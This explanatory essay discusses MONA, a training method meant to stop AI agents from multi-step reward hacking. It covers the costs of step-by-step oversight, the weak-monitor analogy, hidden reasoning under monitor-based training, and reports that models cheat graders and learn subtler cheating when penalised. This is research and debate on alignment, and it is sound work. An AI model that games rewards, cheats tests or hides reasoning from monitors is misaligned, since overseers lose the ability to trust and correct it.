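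A reader of Farquhar and colleagues' blog post suggested testing this by comparing a MONA agent with its overseer model when the overseer chooses actions itself. The agent might copy the overseer's choices, learn actions that the overseer rates highly but that achieve nothing, or find good actions that the overseer wouldn't have thought of.

The team replied that their results already pointed to the last of these. True performance rose during training in the loan task, although the agent and its monitor began as the same model. This is encouraging, but it isn't a clean test, because part of the agent's reward came from whether its loan decisions matched the data, not from the overseer model.

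### Strategies the overseer can't appreciate

Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that AlphaGo's Move 37 is a good example of what approval training would miss. Lee Sedol thought hard about the move instead of dismissing it. Commentators found it unusual but seemed to understand the idea behind it once they had seen it. Filan thinks that a top player of the time might have scored it highly, but that a strong amateur would not have.

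Filan's better examples are opening moves that Go programs introduced. Some look bad on their own and make sense only after about ten more moves, in a game that typically lasts about 200. An overseer who looked ten moves ahead could approve of many of them, so the loss depends on how much effort overseers put into each judgement. Lindner accepted that a program trained on good approval would miss some exceptional moves, but thought it might still become significantly better than any human player.

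An agent limited to strategies that people can follow can still do things that people can't. Farquhar and colleagues note that it could work at a speed and scale no person could match, or devise a new plan and explain to its overseer why the plan would work.

MONA's loss in performance can also look larger than it is. Developers often judge an agent by its observed reward, and MONA does worse on that measure almost by definition because it doesn't maximise total observed reward. In the coding experiment, the agents with the lower observed return wrote better programs. A developer would discover this only with a trustworthy evaluation not used in training, which may be hard to find for the tasks where MONA is most useful.

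Other ways of restraining an agent also have drawbacks. Imitating a person is safer than optimising for approval, but it can't produce an agent better than that person. Filan suspected that a quantilizer would outperform MONA but be harder to set up, since it is unclear how good a result can be before hacking becomes likely. Lindner saw no clear winner, since a designer can make either method more or less cautious, and he wanted experiments that compared them in practice.

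### The labour of scoring every step

If an agent works for eight hours, an overseer gives one score when judging only the result, eight when judging each hour of work, and 480 when judging each minute. At five minutes per judgement, the 480 scores take 40 hours, five times as long as the task.

Myopic training needs less computation because it doesn't pass rewards back to earlier steps. Filan suggested that producing the approval probably takes more resources than this saves, and Lindner agreed. Lindner saw more efficient exploration in some experiments, which may offset part of the difference.

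A model can produce scores much more cheaply than a person, but the developer has to trust the model. The scores also have to be good enough for an agent to learn the task from them, and agents didn't learn it from the scores of Heath's simple classifiers in short training runs.

Uesato and colleagues suggest that overseers give actions nearly equal scores when the choice between them hardly matters and widely spaced scores when it does, so that training concentrates on the important decisions. Standard imitation learning doesn't distinguish important actions from trivial ones. But spacing scores well takes more judgement than ranking the options.

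The methods that best protect the score from the agent's influence also leave the overseer with the least information about outcomes. An overseer who scores an action in advance can later see how it turned out. With decoupled approval, the agent may never take the scored action, so the overseer often can't find out whether the score was right or learn from mistakes.

Larger steps reduce the labour but give the agent more opportunity to hack within a single step. Many tasks divide naturally into steps, such as turns of a conversation or requests to a website. For a robot, Uesato and colleagues suggest that people could judge only the choice of destination, while a separate controller, trained by ordinary RL for that narrow purpose, handles the motors.

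### Whether the costs are worth paying

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA to train the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it caused catastrophic harm, and recommended improving monitoring first.

This approach works only if developers notice the bad behaviour, find a fix that doesn't break the agent, and can switch the agent off and replace it, all before it causes serious damage. Farquhar and colleagues expect these conditions to fail as systems become more capable.

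They make an exception for cases where a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria. Based on their loan experiment, they also warn that developers of existing systems who train a model on a monitor's scores should not optimise over the whole task unless they are willing to tolerate hidden reasoning.

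In the discussion of their early 2025 blog post, the team also argued for waiting because little serious reward hacking was happening. By late 2026 this was no longer true. Christiano argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano, who first proposed approval-directed agents, doesn't think anyone can yet rely on the available fixes.

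The specific reason to use MONA is the risk of hacks that take several steps and that overseers don't recognise. An increase in cheating is not enough to justify it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* links the problem to training on automatically graded tasks, many of which seem to have been malformed or impossible and to have mainly taught models to try cheating. Myopic training with the same grader would still reward any cheating that fits in one step, and a better grader would also improve ordinary RL.

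Researchers were already arguing in early 2025 about whether to prepare for such hacks. In an online discussion, one of MONA's developers recommended research on making MONA competitive with ordinary RL. A sceptic replied that companies would adopt such methods anyway if they made models more useful, and would otherwise ignore them because the evidence that they reduced risk was weak.

The sceptic also expected that the AI systems that companies would typically use to speed up safety research twentyfold wouldn't have invisible long-term hacks. The sceptic therefore thought companies should put their effort into other precautions, such as using weaker models where possible. The advice would have been different if MONA had almost no drawbacks, or if there were decent evidence that it prevented invisible hacks with catastrophic consequences.

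MONA's developer answered that a company might be able to measure the method's benefits even if it could not see the problem. Suppose ordinary RL teaches a coding agent to leave out error checks because this makes the program run faster. When the program later fails, the company blames the failure on the difficulty of anticipating everything. If the company also trained an agent with MONA, it might find that this agent's code caused fewer bugs, even without knowing what was wrong with the first agent.

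The sceptic found this plausible, and thought it would become much more likely once companies saw long-term optimisation cause failures in their products. But the developer warned that a company that waited until then would be disappointed by its first attempt. The training was about as hard as ordinary RL, and companies could use it almost immediately. The difficult part was learning to give approval that makes an agent perform well, which the developer thought nobody had tried. The sceptic doubted that lessons from toy tasks would help, and expected companies to work out whatever step-by-step feedback suited their tasks.

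The 2026 attack on Hugging Face makes the developer's worry seem more plausible, but it isn't the evidence the sceptic asked for, because people discovered the attack and nobody has shown that MONA would have prevented it.

The developer's point about preparation is stronger, because a method that depends on good overseers takes practice. Little of that practice has happened in public. Farquhar and colleagues' core team had moved on to other projects by the time they discussed the post, and Heath's follow-up used only a gridworld.

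### Use by developers

Developers already use a form of short-horizon training for chatbots, since they usually optimise one response at a time. This approach does not carry over directly to agents that work for hours.

MONA originated at Google DeepMind, which has presented it as research. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe it as an alternative strategy their team explored while looking for ways to let weak overseers train strong systems. Most of the team's effort in that area now goes into debate. They say they focus more than before on getting safety work into production, such as monitors for agents that Google uses internally and probes that help prevent misuse, but they don't describe any production use of MONA.

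A reader of the 2025 blog post asked why companies hadn't already adopted MONA if it worked. Rohin Shah declined to speculate publicly about the companies' reasons, but said he could suggest ways for any leading AI company to meet its own goals better.
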